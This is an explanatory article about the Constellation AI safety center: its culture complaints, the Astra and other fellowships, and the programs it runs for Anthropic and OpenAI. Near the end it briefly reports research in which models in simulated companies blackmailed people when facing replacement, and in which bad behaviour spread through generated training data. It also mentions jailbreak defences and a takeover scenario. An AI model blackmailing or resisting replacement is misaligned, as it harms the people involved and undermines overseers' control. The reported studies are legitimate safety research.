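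Contact with the labs also gives nonprofits a way to get their methods adopted. A technique for controlling dangerous models does little good if the companies that build the models never use it. Omega thought it risky for Redwood to rely on personal relationships for this, because even senior employees can't always change what a company does. It cited the OpenAI staff who left to found Anthropic. Omega recommended that Redwood publish more, so that people Redwood would never meet could build on the work. It was right that informal conversation is a poor substitute for a written result that anyone can check, but a lab researcher who has discussed a method with its inventors is probably more likely to read the paper.

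Company confidentiality limits all of these exchanges. Lab employees generally can't discuss unreleased models, unpublished training methods or security details, which is the information that would help outsiders most. They can explain why a published test seems badly designed, for example, but often can't say that their next model fails it.

Lab researchers often give advice without the evidence behind it. When one says "I wouldn't work on that", a listener may reasonably infer that the company has tried it and failed, but has no good way to tell whether the researcher just finds the subject boring. If a nonprofit privately persuades a lab to fix a weakness, the models become safer, but the public and other companies may never learn that the weakness existed.

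Constellation's facilities staff control physical access by issuing badges, monitoring cameras and checking in visitors. Constellation describes its community as one that "values both openness and safety". These measures can keep strangers away from laptops, but they do little to stop people inside from overhearing a conversation at the next table. Constellation doesn't appear to publish any rules about what people may repeat outside.

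### Complaints about comfort and inclusion

In 2023 Omega reported that several people in effective altruism felt uncomfortable visiting or using Constellation. Their reasons included an unhealthy work culture and a lack of women and people from racial minorities. Between five and ten people, two or three of them Constellation members, told Omega that others saw them more as potential dates than as colleagues. Omega also heard from people who felt pressure to agree with those around them, which is more relevant to Constellation's influence on research.

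Omega thought these problems were worse at Constellation than at comparable offices in the area, such as those of Open Philanthropy and Lightcone. It said the people who had complained were also worried that the offices' leaders paid little attention to the problems, and it recommended formal and informal ways to raise concerns.

The numbers are small and approximate, and Omega didn't report how many people it had asked. The five to ten people described experiences "both in and out of Constellation", so some of these happened elsewhere. Omega acknowledged that friendships, dating and work overlap throughout the local effective altruism community, and that Redwood wasn't to blame for that.

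But AI safety is a mostly male field, so two or three members could have been a noticeable share of the women who used the office. People who dislike a place also tend to stop going, and Omega's count of members would have missed anyone who had already left.

A woman who worked at ARC Evals gave a quite different account in the comments. She felt very comfortable at Constellation and had never felt that people there cared more about her dating potential than her ideas. She cautioned that this was limited evidence, since she was socially close to Redwood, was happy to hold her ground, and sometimes didn't notice things that bothered other people. Her experience shows that not everyone was uncomfortable there, but people with less confidence or fewer friends in the building could easily have had a worse time.

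Bill Zito replied on Constellation's behalf that its leaders cared a lot about making the culture welcoming and comfortable, but he neither confirmed nor disputed the specific complaints. Zito invited feedback by email, and Neel Nanda suggested an anonymous form. Zito answered that Constellation had one for internal use but hadn't set it up to work well for outsiders.

That gap was unfortunate because it affected people who had stayed away or stopped coming and who might be reluctant to complain to a named manager.

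There appears to be no later independent account of whether the atmosphere improved. Constellation now especially encourages women and underrepresented minorities to apply for its visiting fellowship, which may change who comes but does not address how people treat them. For more than a year after the complaints, Constellation did not make its culture anyone's main job. It admitted that nobody had ever been in charge of it in an advertisement published in late 2024 at the earliest. The later position for improving members' experience was a more substantial step, but Constellation has published no survey results from it.

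A shared office also makes complaints harder to handle. In an ordinary workplace, someone who has a problem with a colleague can go to their common employer. At Constellation, the colleague may work for a different nonprofit or an AI company, where the complainant's employer has no authority. Constellation can withdraw a person's access to the building, but it doesn't publicly explain who makes that decision or what happens if the person belongs to an organization it especially wants to keep.

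## The Astra Fellowship, visiting fellowship, residency and incubator

Before Constellation had its own fellowships, it worked with Redwood Research on two training programs, mainly for people early in their careers. The Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) taught the practical machine learning that safety research requires, and REMIX was a month of research into the internal workings of AI models.

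*Apply to the Constellation Visiting Researcher Program and Astra Fellowship* (AF, billz and colleagues, 2023) reports that by October 2023 more than 15 former participants were working on AI safety at seven organizations, but it doesn't give the total number of participants. That year, the ARC Evals employee who answered Omega's complaints about the office's atmosphere said that Redwood's field-building had been ARC Evals' biggest single source of hires, with three employees and two people on work trials. That count includes people who had only applied to Redwood or worked there, so not all five can be attributed to the bootcamps. She also said MLAB was by far the best teaching she had experienced. Another participant was impressed by the quality but had taken the course a year or two too late to get the most from it, and thought it might have distracted Redwood from its main work.

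### The first Astra cohort

Constellation announced the Astra Fellowship in October 2023 for people who wanted to do safety research under an experienced adviser. The fellowship had around 20 places and ran from January to April 2024. Applicants had about three weeks to apply, and Constellation planned to decide by December 1.

The first fellows got less organized help than later ones. Advisers decided when and how to meet them. Constellation provided office space, meals, talks and chances to get feedback, and said it might offer tutoring in the MLAB curriculum before the program began. It also covered housing and travel, but not the stipend. According to an old passage still on Constellation's *Visiting Fellows* page, AI Safety Support, an Australian charity, had agreed to give accepted applicants $15,000 each for ten weeks of independent research.

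Astra's closest competitor was MATS, another program that pairs aspiring safety researchers with mentors, mostly in Berkeley. Someone asked under the announcement how to choose between them, and Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, replied that four people were advising in both programs: Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, Ethan Perez, Evan Hubinger and Owain Evans. Kidd recommended MATS for its larger cohort of 50 to 60, its experienced research coaches and its alumni network. But he called Astra "obviously" better for people interested mainly in AI governance, the ethics of AI, or broad questions about how AI will develop. Astra's advisers on those subjects included Daniel Kokotajlo, Richard Ngo, Rob Long and several Open Philanthropy researchers, and fellows could also work with ARC Evals.

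### Astra's return in 2026

Astra then stopped for more than a year. In a 2025 advertisement for research program managers, Constellation listed Astra among things it had done "previously", but described its support for MATS and Anthropic's fellows as current. Constellation doesn't seem to have explained the gap. Applications reopened in late August 2025 for a second cohort, which started in January 2026. Opportunities for Youth's *Constellation Astra Fellowship 2026* (2025), a repost of the call, described a program of three to six months. Fellows did three months and could extend for another three.

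| | First cohort | Second cohort | Third cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | January 8 to April 1, 2024 | January 5 to March 31, 2026, with an extension to the end of June | September 2026 to February 2027 |
| Places | Around 20 | Not published | Not published |
| Stipend | $15,000 for ten weeks, from an outside charity | $8,400 a month | $8,400 a month |
| Housing | Covered | Not among the listed benefits | Not among the listed benefits |
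| Computing, empirical fellows | No budget stated | About $15,000 a month | Up to $15,000 a month |

The third cohort has two streams. Fellows in the empirical stream run experiments on machine learning systems, for example to measure what a model can do or to find ways to supervise models on tasks that people struggle to check. Fellows in the strategy and governance stream study what governments, companies and the AI safety field should do. Constellation created this stream because organizations in its building said that even graduates of established programs often lacked strategic judgment and the initiative to act on it.

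The strategy stream accepts three kinds of applicant. Some are junior people with good references or writing samples but less than about a year of full-time safety work. Others are mid-career professionals in fields such as law, national security or policy who have had some contact with AI safety. A few have worked on safety for years and want to pursue a neglected problem without a mentor. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* call mentions a "high bar" for this independent route and suggests topics such as how to prevent a small group from using AI to seize power.

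Constellation says on its *Astra Fellowship* page that applicants need no earlier experience in AI safety, and cleverhack repeats this in its directory. This is misleading for the strategy stream, where applicants are expected to be deeply familiar with catastrophic risks from AI. It is more accurate for the empirical stream, where applicants need strong Python programming skills but only basic knowledge of machine learning and safety, though some mentors want more.

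### Selection and mentors

Applicants to the empirical stream go through an initial screening, a coding test with a reference check, longer work tests, and then an interview. In the strategy stream, mentors set their own work tests or ask for writing samples before the interview, so one mentor can reject a candidate another might have accepted.

Applicants need at least two references, and Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* call encourages them to include one from someone in the Constellation network if they can. Selectors can learn more from a referee whose standards they know. But the preference helps people who have already spent time near Berkeley or in another safety program, and a good engineer at an ordinary software company is unlikely to know anyone in the network. Constellation doesn't say how much weight it gives such a reference.

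It also doesn't publish the number of applicants or fellows for either 2026 cohort, so Astra's acceptance rate is unknown. cleverhack cites an estimate of roughly 3% to 10% for selective full-time programs in the field, but that range may not apply to Astra.

Constellation publishes a list of 45 mentors, divided between the two streams. Of the 11 empirical mentors, five work at Redwood, the organization that created Constellation. Three more, from OpenAI and Anthropic, take part through their companies' own fellowships, and the other three come from two nonprofits, Truthful AI and SecureBio. Redwood therefore provides most of the mentors for applicants who want to do experiments within Astra itself rather than in a company's program.

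The strategy list is longer and more varied, with mentors from the research organization RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and several small nonprofits. But 13 of its 34 mentors work at Coefficient Giving. Fellows could learn a lot from them about how grantmakers choose between projects, and grantmaking is one of the jobs the field has trouble filling. Coefficient Giving is also Constellation's main known funder, and its employees help choose and supervise people whose fellowship it may be paying for. A fellow who later starts an organization may have to ask a former mentor's colleagues for money.

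Some former fellows have come back as mentors. Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean and Aryan Bhatt were in the first cohort. Bhatt, whom Shlegeris mentored, now runs a team at Redwood.

### From matching to the end of the fellowship

At the start of the program, an empirical fellow gets a mentor, hears project proposals from the mentor's organization, and chooses one with the mentor. A doctoral student may spend a year finding a question, but the fellowship lasts only five months, and a fellow who spent two of them choosing a topic would have little time left to run experiments. The mentor's organization also usually knows which questions it wants answered. The drawback of this approach is that fellows mostly work on problems that established researchers have already chosen.

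Fellows work full time and meet weekly with both their mentor and a research manager provided by Constellation. If a fellow's experiment keeps failing because the rented computers run out of memory, the mentor can say whether it is worth saving, but may be traveling or busy with research. The research manager's job is to notice the delay, help the fellow fix it or change the plan, and raise any problem between fellow and mentor before it ruins the project. Constellation's 2025 advertisement described the job as a mixture of coaching and managing people, projects and performance. It offered $130,000 to $200,000 a year and asked for at least two to five years of management experience, preferably with researchers or engineers. In its work with Anthropic's fellows, Constellation had also seen "limited promising evidence" that managers could contribute enough to deserve authorship on papers. Kidd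 had claimed research coaching as one of MATS's advantages in 2023, so Astra has probably become more like its competitor.

Most fellows work in Berkeley. Those based in Britain can use the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office for safety researchers, and Constellation allows remote work in rare cases. Besides doing research, strategy fellows practice explaining how their work would lead to results and test their plans against the incentives of policymakers and AI companies.

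Constellation expects many fellows to join the organizations that mentor them. The fellowship gives those organizations a long time to assess a possible employee, and someone else pays for most of it. Fellows who don't get or want such a job can ask Constellation's talent team for introductions, and those who want to start something new can get help with hiring, fundraising and administration. Constellation says that over 80% of the first cohort now work full time in AI safety, but that figure doesn't measure how many would have done so without Astra.

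### What an Astra fellow costs

An empirical fellow on the 2026 terms receives a $42,000 stipend over five months and can spend up to about $75,000 on computing. The total of about $117,000 excludes what Constellation pays for the office, meals and staff. A strategy fellow receives the same stipend and a $2,000 travel budget, for a total of $44,000, so two strategy fellows cost less than one empirical fellow who spends the full computing allowance.

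Constellation offers the third cohort "up to" $15,000 a month for computing, but some projects will need much less. For example, testing a model through a company's paid interface can be cheap compared with repeatedly retraining a large one. The $117,000 is therefore closer to a maximum than an average.

Staff would add to the cost. Five months of a research manager's salary, on the advertised range, is between $54,000 and $83,000. If one manager looked after eight fellows, which is only an assumption, that would add roughly $7,000 to $10,000 per fellow. The mentors' time is also a cost, but their employers mostly cover it.

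MATS currently provides $1,250 a week for living costs and $2,000 a week for computing, or $3,250 in total. Astra provides about $5,400 a week for an empirical fellow. However, MATS also provides housing in Berkeley, while Astra fellows apparently pay rent from their stipends, so the difference in what fellows can save is smaller than it looks. Astra's larger computing allowance is a clearer advantage for people with expensive experiments.

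### The visiting fellowship

The visiting fellowship grew out of the Visiting Researcher Program that Constellation announced alongside Astra in 2023. That program had places for around 20 researchers and lasted less than eight weeks. Constellation has since extended the stay to three to six months.

The visiting fellowship is much simpler than Astra and doesn't assign fellows a mentor or project. Someone new to the field could easily spend the three months without knowing what to work on, which is one reason to require applicants to be working full time on safety already. The requirement also keeps costs down, because employers or grants normally continue to pay the fellows' living expenses. For people without that support, Constellation says it may arrange a paid residency or help them find funding.

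In its LessWrong announcement, Constellation aimed the program at people who hadn't spent much time in its office, particularly those from outside the Bay Area. Few of them would want to pay rent in Berkeley while keeping a home in London or Montreal, so many probably couldn't come without free housing and travel. Constellation expects fellows to come in three days a week and gives in-person collaboration as a main reason. A fellow who visited only once a week would miss most of the conversations over meals. The rule suits that purpose, but it excludes people who can't leave a teaching job or their children for three months.

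The 2024 fellows worked on a wide range of subjects. Sarah Schwettmann, then at MIT, studied how to automate the analysis of what happens inside AI models. Aishwarya Saxena, a lawyer, looked at how liability and insurance could encourage developers of language models to behave responsibly. Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, worked on the shared systems that people would need in order to trust AI agents, such as ways of tracing an agent's actions to the person using it.

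Constellation quotes another former fellow, Erik Jenner of Google DeepMind, as saying that ideas Jenner learned about there later became highly influential in the field and in Jenner's own work. If Jenner is right, visitors benefited partly by hearing about research before it was published, which gave them a head start over people outside the building.

Constellation has also supported individual researchers through a separate program, the Constellation Residency. It still mentioned the residency in 2025 but no longer lists it among its main programs. The Generator Residency and the Founders Residency are different programs that began later.

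### Three pieces of work by fellows

Felix Binder moved to AI safety from cognitive science and credits Astra with helping. Binder is the first author of *Looking Inward* (2024), and three of Astra's first advisers, Evans, Perez and Long, are co-authors. The paper is about whether a language model can know things about itself that it couldn't have learned from its training data.

The researchers trained one model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations, such as whether its answer to a given question would favor a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model to predict the first one's behavior from examples of it. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which suggests that it had some special access to itself. It still did better after the researchers changed its behavior with further training, so it wasn't just repeating facts about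 its old behavior.

This worked only on simple tasks, and the models' skill at predicting themselves didn't carry over to very different situations. The result is still useful for safety, because if models can report on themselves, researchers might eventually learn about their goals by asking, though a model that can report accurately might still deliberately give inaccurate answers.

Alex Mallen's visiting fellowship project dealt with a more practical problem. People often teach a model to judge something, such as whether an answer is correct, by showing it examples that humans have labeled. Expert labels are reliable but expensive, and cheaper ones contain more mistakes. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024), Mallen and Nora Belrose asked which to buy with a limited budget.

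The best choice of labels depended on the budget and on what the model already knew. Many cheap labels worked best in some cases and a few good ones in others. In between, a mixture gave higher accuracy for less money than either kind alone. Adding a few worked examples to the model's instructions improved accuracy by up to five percentage points at the same cost. The researchers used yes-or-no questions about language with known answers because they needed to measure accuracy, but the method matters most for questions that even experts can't answer reliably. Mallen worked on this with a team at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that does open research on language models, and Constellation mainly provided a place to work and people to work alongside.

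Astra's best-known product by far is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Lifland and Dean began writing with Kokotajlo, their mentor in the first cohort. They published it in 2025 with Thomas Larsen and the blogger Scott Alexander. It describes a fictional American company whose AI systems take over programming and then AI research during 2027, which sharply speeds up progress. It has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against a Chinese competitor and loses control of its AI, which kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down long enough to build systems that people can trust, but a small group ends up with enormous power.

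A scenario's value depends on whether its steps are plausible and whether the forecasts behind them turn out well, and the year in this one's title hasn't started. The scenario led to a lasting organization, the AI Futures Project, which Lifland, Dean and Kokotajlo founded together. Lifland and Dean attribute the start of their work with Kokotajlo to Astra.

### The Generator Residency

Constellation and Kairos, an organization that runs AI safety training programs, announced the Generator Residency in spring 2026. They designed it for "generalists", meaning people who run programs, manage staff, organize events, recruit or start organizations.

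The two organizers argued that the field had invested far too little in such people. By their count, about 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while seven programs for everyone else would train about 300. Employers had told them that a research vacancy often attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies might attract hundreds of applicants, of whom at most five were suitable. A researcher could also move from an introductory course to a fellowship and then to a junior job, but a good organizer had no obvious next step after running a student group.

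These figures come from people promoting their own program, and the evidence they give is mixed. The organizers also estimated that a few hundred people did non-research work in AI safety, compared with a few thousand researchers. By those rough estimates, generalists had about as many training places per existing job as researchers did. The evidence from employers is stronger because it concerns jobs they were trying to fill. But "suitable" meant committed to the mission and well informed about AI safety as well as competent, so some of the shortage may disappear if employers relax those requirements. The organizers replied that employers can already do this in finance or law but not in program management, where a person without background knowledge would miss important opportunities.

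The first Generator Residency ran from June 15 to August 28, 2026. Residents received $6,000 a month, housing, travel and a project budget. They spent the first few weeks meeting people and writing proposals, then about two months on a project, alone or in a group, with advice from experienced staff at organizations such as Redwood and METR. Selected residents could continue for another three months. The organizers hope that by late August 2027, a year after the residency ended, most of those looking for work will have full-time jobs at organizations they consider important.

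Constellation and Kairos accepted 27 people. According to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, their projects included:

- The Lateral Workshop, a three-day event in September for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety.
- The Longitude DC Intensive, an eight-day policy program in Washington for 15 people.
- Talent Commons, a directory that lets organizations share information about applicants and program participants who have agreed to it. MATS, Constellation and Kairos were helping to prepare a pilot.
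- A weekend at Lighthaven for 40 successful competitive debaters, to persuade them to take AI risk seriously.
- A platform on which researchers can interview AI models about their possible welfare and annotate the answers.

Matthew Kenney, who built the interview platform, also tested whether models can describe decision rules they learned in training. Their descriptions contained some real information but were weak and changed with the wording of the question. This fits fairly well with the limits Binder and colleagues found.

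Projects also changed. In the summer, Fernando Smith was building M3 as a "mentorless matching platform" for AI security. By November it had become the paid fellowship listed in cleverhack's directory. Such a change is normal for a new project, and M3 and Longitude had at least begun inviting applications from outsiders.

Some residents worked inside existing organizations instead. Eliana Du assisted Nicole Ross, including with the search for the center's next chief executive, and Sean Ahrens helped prepare the new version of Constellation's incubator. Dillon Nguyen and Vy Tran helped the AI Futures Project launch its next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. These placements gave residents experience that is easy for employers to recognize and provided Constellation with extra staff while it was without a permanent leader.

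About two thirds of the residents whose work the post describes were trying to recruit, train, advise or match people for AI safety. This follows from the program's purpose, but it makes the results hard to judge. A workshop that sends ten people to a fellowship does good only if the fellowship helps them do useful work they wouldn't have done otherwise. If the field really has many more qualified researchers than research jobs, recruiting more may mostly add to the number who can't find one. Projects that find managers or security experts are easier to justify by the organizers' own argument.

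### From ARC Evals to the Founders Residency

ARC Evals was the first clear example of a new organization that started in the Constellation office, before Constellation had a formal program for founders. The small team did not have to find or run its own office, and it could hire from the bootcamps. But ARC Evals already had an institutional home in the Alignment Research Center, so the Constellation office probably made its start easier without being the reason it existed.

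Constellation's first formal incubator was open to people at a much earlier stage. According to Constellation, founders could apply at any time, even if they had a strong wish to start something but no settled idea. They stayed for four months, with a possible extension, and came in at least two days a week. The program admitted only founders, not their employees, and offered introductions to investors, donors, government agencies and frontier labs.

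It isn't clear whether participants received funding. Constellation's overview of its programs still lists "four months of funding", but the replacement program, the Founders Residency, offers none directly. The overview probably describes an older arrangement.

The Founders Residency is for teams that have already tested their plan with people who know the subject but lack the hires or relationships they need to grow. They may have some early funding and a few members. Constellation thinks that those still exploring ideas have plenty of support elsewhere and sends them to Astra, while established organizations already have contacts and a reputation. Nonprofits and companies can both apply, and Constellation takes no equity.

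Applicants supply references and explain what they are building, how they have tested it and why they need to be at Constellation. Strong candidates then have one or two conversations with the head of the program. The first residency runs from January 11 to July 2, 2027, and has room for six organizations, each of which can bring up to four people.

After an introductory week, teams do their own work with no curriculum. They meet their staff adviser regularly and have a review in about the fourth month. They can ask for introductions to funders that make grants of $250,000 or more. Constellation won't do their accounts or act as the legal sponsor that some new nonprofits need before they can accept donations. It expects most teams to move to their own offices afterwards.

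Constellation doesn't appear to publish a list of organizations that went through the earlier incubator, or how many survived. The founders of the AI Futures Project met through Astra, so its success doesn't show what the incubator achieved. The new program will also be difficult to judge, because a team with a tested plan and funding would probably exist without it. Six months in Berkeley could usually do no more than help such a team hire better people, raise more money or drop a bad plan sooner.

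## Fellowships run for Anthropic and OpenAI

Constellation also does much of the practical work of running two AI companies' fellowships. The larger one, the Anthropic Fellows Program, has had more than 200 participants since early 2025, compared with around 20 in Astra's first cohort. The other, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, is a pilot that was due to start in September 2026.

### Who does what in the Anthropic program

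Anthropic sets the research priorities and provides the mentors and money. According to its current program page, mentors "pitch" project ideas to the fellows, who choose one and shape it with the mentor. Fellows then work on the project full time for four months and aim to produce something public, usually a paper.

For 2026, Anthropic offered fellows a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) puts the stipend at a little over $65,000 for the four months. With computing, a fellow could cost Anthropic about $125,000, excluding mentors' time and any payments to Constellation. The computing allowance is about the same as Astra's, but the monthly stipend is almost twice as high.

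The "Apply here" link on Anthropic's posting leads to Constellation's application site, and applicants get updates from a Constellation address. Constellation also manages the interviews, runs the Berkeley workspace, and supports safety and security fellows during the program. Other fellows work in London or remotely.

Anthropic doesn't explain who makes the final choice of fellows, and it may not be whoever manages the interviews. Anthropic's clearest description of the selection process, from August 2025, includes a 90-minute programming test, a 55-minute coding interview, a five-hour take-home project and a short research discussion with an Anthropic team lead. Anthropic's researchers probably make the final decision, since they have to supervise the fellows. But cleverhack cites an acceptance rate of about 1.6% on more than 2,000 applications, which would mean that some 30 people got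 in. Few of the rejected applicants can have spoken to an Anthropic researcher, so whoever runs the early stages has a lot of influence.

Fellows mainly use open models and public interfaces that any customer can pay for. This makes their work easier to publish and makes it practical for them to work at Constellation, since a fellow using an unreleased model could hardly share an office with people from other organizations.

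### When the partnership began

Anthropic launched its fellowship program in December 2024 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, who were to start in March 2025 on $2,100 a week. It promised them space in shared offices that also hosted other safety researchers. In Berkeley, that could have meant Constellation or FAR.AI, which also has a shared office there, but Anthropic didn't name either organization in the announcement.

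The first firm evidence of the center's role is Constellation's 2025 advertisement for a *Research Program Manager*, which mentioned its support for Anthropic's fellows. A job site had copied the advertisement by September of that year. It is harder to tell when Constellation began recruiting the fellows. Anthropic wrote in its August 2025 posting that a "third-party talent partner" would employ them, which could mean Constellation or an ordinary payroll company. By January 2026, Anthropic was calling Constellation its "official recruiting partner".

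Henry Sleight, who handles special projects at Constellation, had earlier been an Astra fellow under Ethan Perez, one of Anthropic's mentors. He had also built up MATS's London program, working closely with its mentors at Anthropic.

Constellation hasn't published how many Anthropic fellows it has recruited, hosted or supported. The total of more than 200 fellows is an upper limit for each of these numbers, because it includes people in London, people working remotely, and possibly early fellows from before Constellation was involved.

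Anthropic's figures on what fellows produce have changed as the program has grown. In January 2026 it reported that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. In May it attributed that figure to "one of our earlier cohorts", and on its current page it reports that over 65% of all fellows publish work. The current figure may be lower because the most recent fellows are still writing, or because some papers have been written but not made public. But the narrower wording in May suggests that not every cohort had matched the early result.

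### Applicants for work outside safety

The program now covers more than safety. In a May 2026 posting, Anthropic listed five workstreams: safety, security, the performance of machine learning systems, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), and economics and societal impacts. Some projects are about "capabilities", meaning they aim to make models more powerful or efficient.

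Constellation supports only the safety and security fellows, while Anthropic supports those on capabilities projects itself. However, all applicants used the same Constellation portal. Anthropic asked which workstream they preferred but by default considered them for all five. Someone who applied through Constellation to do safety research could therefore be considered for capabilities work.

This is hard to reconcile with Constellation's purpose of preventing AI catastrophes. The shared portal may have been just an administrative convenience. People who think the world is safer with a cautious company among the leaders might not mind helping Anthropic compete, but Constellation doesn't seem to have made that argument publicly.

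Anthropic wrote in May that it was working to separate the applications in future rounds, but it isn't clear whether it has. In September, USC Viterbi's *Apply today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) gave students one link for all five tracks of the January 2027 cohort, but that link led to Anthropic's general program page, which may link to separate forms.

### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI announced its fellowship on April 6, 2026, saying it would support independent research on safety and alignment and develop "the next generation of talent" (OpenAI, 2026). It sought work on subjects such as safety evaluation, the oversight of AI agents, privacy and severe misuse, and invited applications from social scientists and security specialists as well as computer scientists.

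OpenAI seems to divide the work with Constellation much as Anthropic does, though it describes the arrangement in less detail. OpenAI provides mentors, a stipend and computing support. Fellows can work at Constellation or remotely, and must produce substantial research, such as a paper or a dataset. They get credits for OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems. Applicants with questions had to write to a Constellation address, so the center was at least handling inquiries. Its research programs team also lists the fellowship among those it supports.

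| | Anthropic Fellows | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Astra, third cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Late September or October 2026 | September 14, 2026 | September 2026 |
| Length | Four months | Just under five months | Five months |
| Deadline | Rolling | May 3, 2026 | May 3, 2026 |
| Stipend | $3,850 a week | Monthly, amount not in the announcement | $8,400 a month |
| Computing | About $15,000 a month | Amount not in the announcement | Up to $15,000 a month for empirical fellows |
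| Workplace | Berkeley, London or remote | Berkeley or remote | Mostly Berkeley |

OpenAI's fellowship and Astra had the same deadline and cover almost the same months. This probably saves Constellation work, and it lets fellows from both programs get to know each other. It also means Constellation was recruiting for its own program and a company's at the same time, quite possibly among the same people. Constellation doesn't explain publicly what happens when someone applies to both, or whether it shares test results and references between the programs.

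OpenAI planned to notify successful applicants by July 25, and the first cohort was due to be a little over halfway through the fellowship at the start of December, according to the published schedule. Neither OpenAI nor Constellation seems to have announced who the fellows are, how many there are or what they're working on. That isn't unusual before there are results, but it means there is nothing yet to judge the pilot by.

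### The criticism in April 2026

The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced the fellowship a few hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation of the company by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They reported that OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings. When they asked to talk to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "What do you mean by existential safety? That's not, like, a thing." Farrow pointed out the timing on social media.

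The timing is weak evidence that OpenAI created the fellowship in response to the article, because a program with an application form, a partner and a schedule running into the following year takes more than a few hours to arrange. But OpenAI could have chosen the day it announced the fellowship with the article in mind, since its representative had talked to the journalists and it presumably knew an article was coming.

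The Next Web's more serious objection was that paying outsiders to study safety does not rebuild the teams OpenAI had lost. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power over four years to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed a second team that October and a third in February 2026.

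Fellows can't replace such teams, because they can't examine a model before its release without access to internal systems, and most of them will leave after five months. OpenAI didn't claim that they would replace anyone, and outside research can be worth funding whatever happens inside the company. But the criticism is fair if OpenAI cites the fellowship as evidence of how seriously it takes safety. Leike, who criticized OpenAI, now endorses the Anthropic program on the program's web page. Constellation helps to find researchers for both companies.

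### What Constellation is paid

No public source confirms that either company pays Constellation or gives an amount. Constellation's 2023 tax return predates the Anthropic program. Later returns may show more income from services, but Constellation would probably combine it with desk fees and wouldn't have to name the customers.

If Anthropic and OpenAI pay Constellation to run the fellowships, it has income that it could lose by displeasing them. It could easily give up a contract that covered two salaries, but not one that paid for most of its research programs team. If the companies don't pay, Constellation's donors are covering recruiting costs that the companies could easily afford themselves.

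Constellation doesn't appear to have published a policy on conflicts of interest either. American charities report on Form 990 whether they have a written one, so Constellation's returns should include an answer. But these policies normally deal with the private interests of directors and staff, such as a director's ownership of a firm that the charity hires. More relevant rules would cover what a company may ask about people in the building, who sees applicants' data, and whether staff who work on a company's fellowship also help decide which of its critics get desks.

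### Why a safety nonprofit might do this

Constellation's *Research Program Manager* claims that the field has more good project ideas, more talented people who want to work on them and more experts willing to give feedback than anyone has the capacity to bring together. On this view, Constellation can make a program useful without owning it, by providing the managers, desks and recruiting while a company provides the rest.

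The companies add mentors. Astra lists eight empirical mentors who don't come through a company's fellowship, while Anthropic alone named 15 potential mentors in January 2026. Constellation publishes praise of its office from one of them, Sam Marks. In its first announcement, Anthropic argued that safety needed a broader pool of researchers and more diverse perspectives. It was also open about getting something in return, writing that outside collaborators sped up progress toward "our AI safety priorities".

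The arrangement suggests that fellows can also learn how researchers at a leading company choose experiments and which methods they have stopped using. Company confidentiality limits what fellows can learn this way, as it does in office conversations.

The companies use some of the fellows' research. Anthropic credits one fellow with a quick way to respond to "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The method needs only a handful of example attacks to block whole classes of similar ones. Anthropic calls it a key component of the protections it uses for models above a certain level of risk. A nonprofit that published the same method could only have hoped that a company would adopt it. Anthropic makes these claims on a page meant to attract applicants and doesn't mention where the fellow worked or whether Constellation was involved.

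### What it could cost in independence

Nobody seems to have publicly argued that these fellowships compromise Constellation. Omega's 2023 post came before both programs and was about Redwood's reliance on friendly contacts at the labs. The concerns below are therefore inferences from how the programs work.

Constellation could come to depend on the companies' goodwill. For example, a nonprofit with desks there might publish an evaluation that embarrasses OpenAI a month before OpenAI decides whether to repeat its pilot. Constellation has no say over the evaluation, but it decides who gets space and whom it invites to speak. A manager at Constellation could start worrying about the next such report even if nobody at OpenAI complained. The companies could also leave fairly easily. Anthropic seems to have taken fellowship applications itself as recently as August 2025, and OpenAI has committed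 to only one cohort.

There is no public case of Constellation discouraging criticism of either company, and some evidence suggests that it doesn't. In the summer of 2026, when it was already recruiting for both, Constellation let two of its Generator residents help the AI Futures Project launch its successor to *AI 2027*, a scenario that had portrayed AI companies unfavorably. Having two rival clients also makes Constellation less dependent on either, though this wouldn't help much where the companies' interests coincide, such as on regulation that both opposed.

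The companies also strongly influence what fellows study. Anthropic requires projects to be "aligned with our research priorities", and its mentors propose them. This is common in the field. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg treats the projects offered by four other programs as a guide to what senior researchers are pursuing. Astra's empirical stream works in much the same way, but Anthropic, unlike these programs, sells the systems its fellows study.

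Fellows have still published alarming results. In one project, they put 16 leading models in simulated companies, where they let the models read sensitive information and send emails on their own. Some models, from several developers, took harmful actions, including blackmail, when they faced being replaced or had goals that conflicted with the company's.

In another project, a model with a preference for owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. The researchers found that bad behavior could spread in the same way, even after careful filtering of the data, but only between models built on the same base. This is a concern for any company that trains models on the output of other models. Owain Evans, an Astra adviser from its first cohort, helped mentor the project alongside Anthropic staff.

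Both projects were about how models behave. The research areas Anthropic lists for its safety fellows are all technical, and none covers the company's own behavior, such as whether it keeps its safety commitments or releases models too early. Anthropic can hardly be expected to pay for that work through a recruitment program. But if Constellation devotes more of its staff, desks and attention to company fellowships, a smaller share will go to such questions. They would fit best in Astra's strategy and governance stream, whose fellows get about half as much money a month as Anthropic's.

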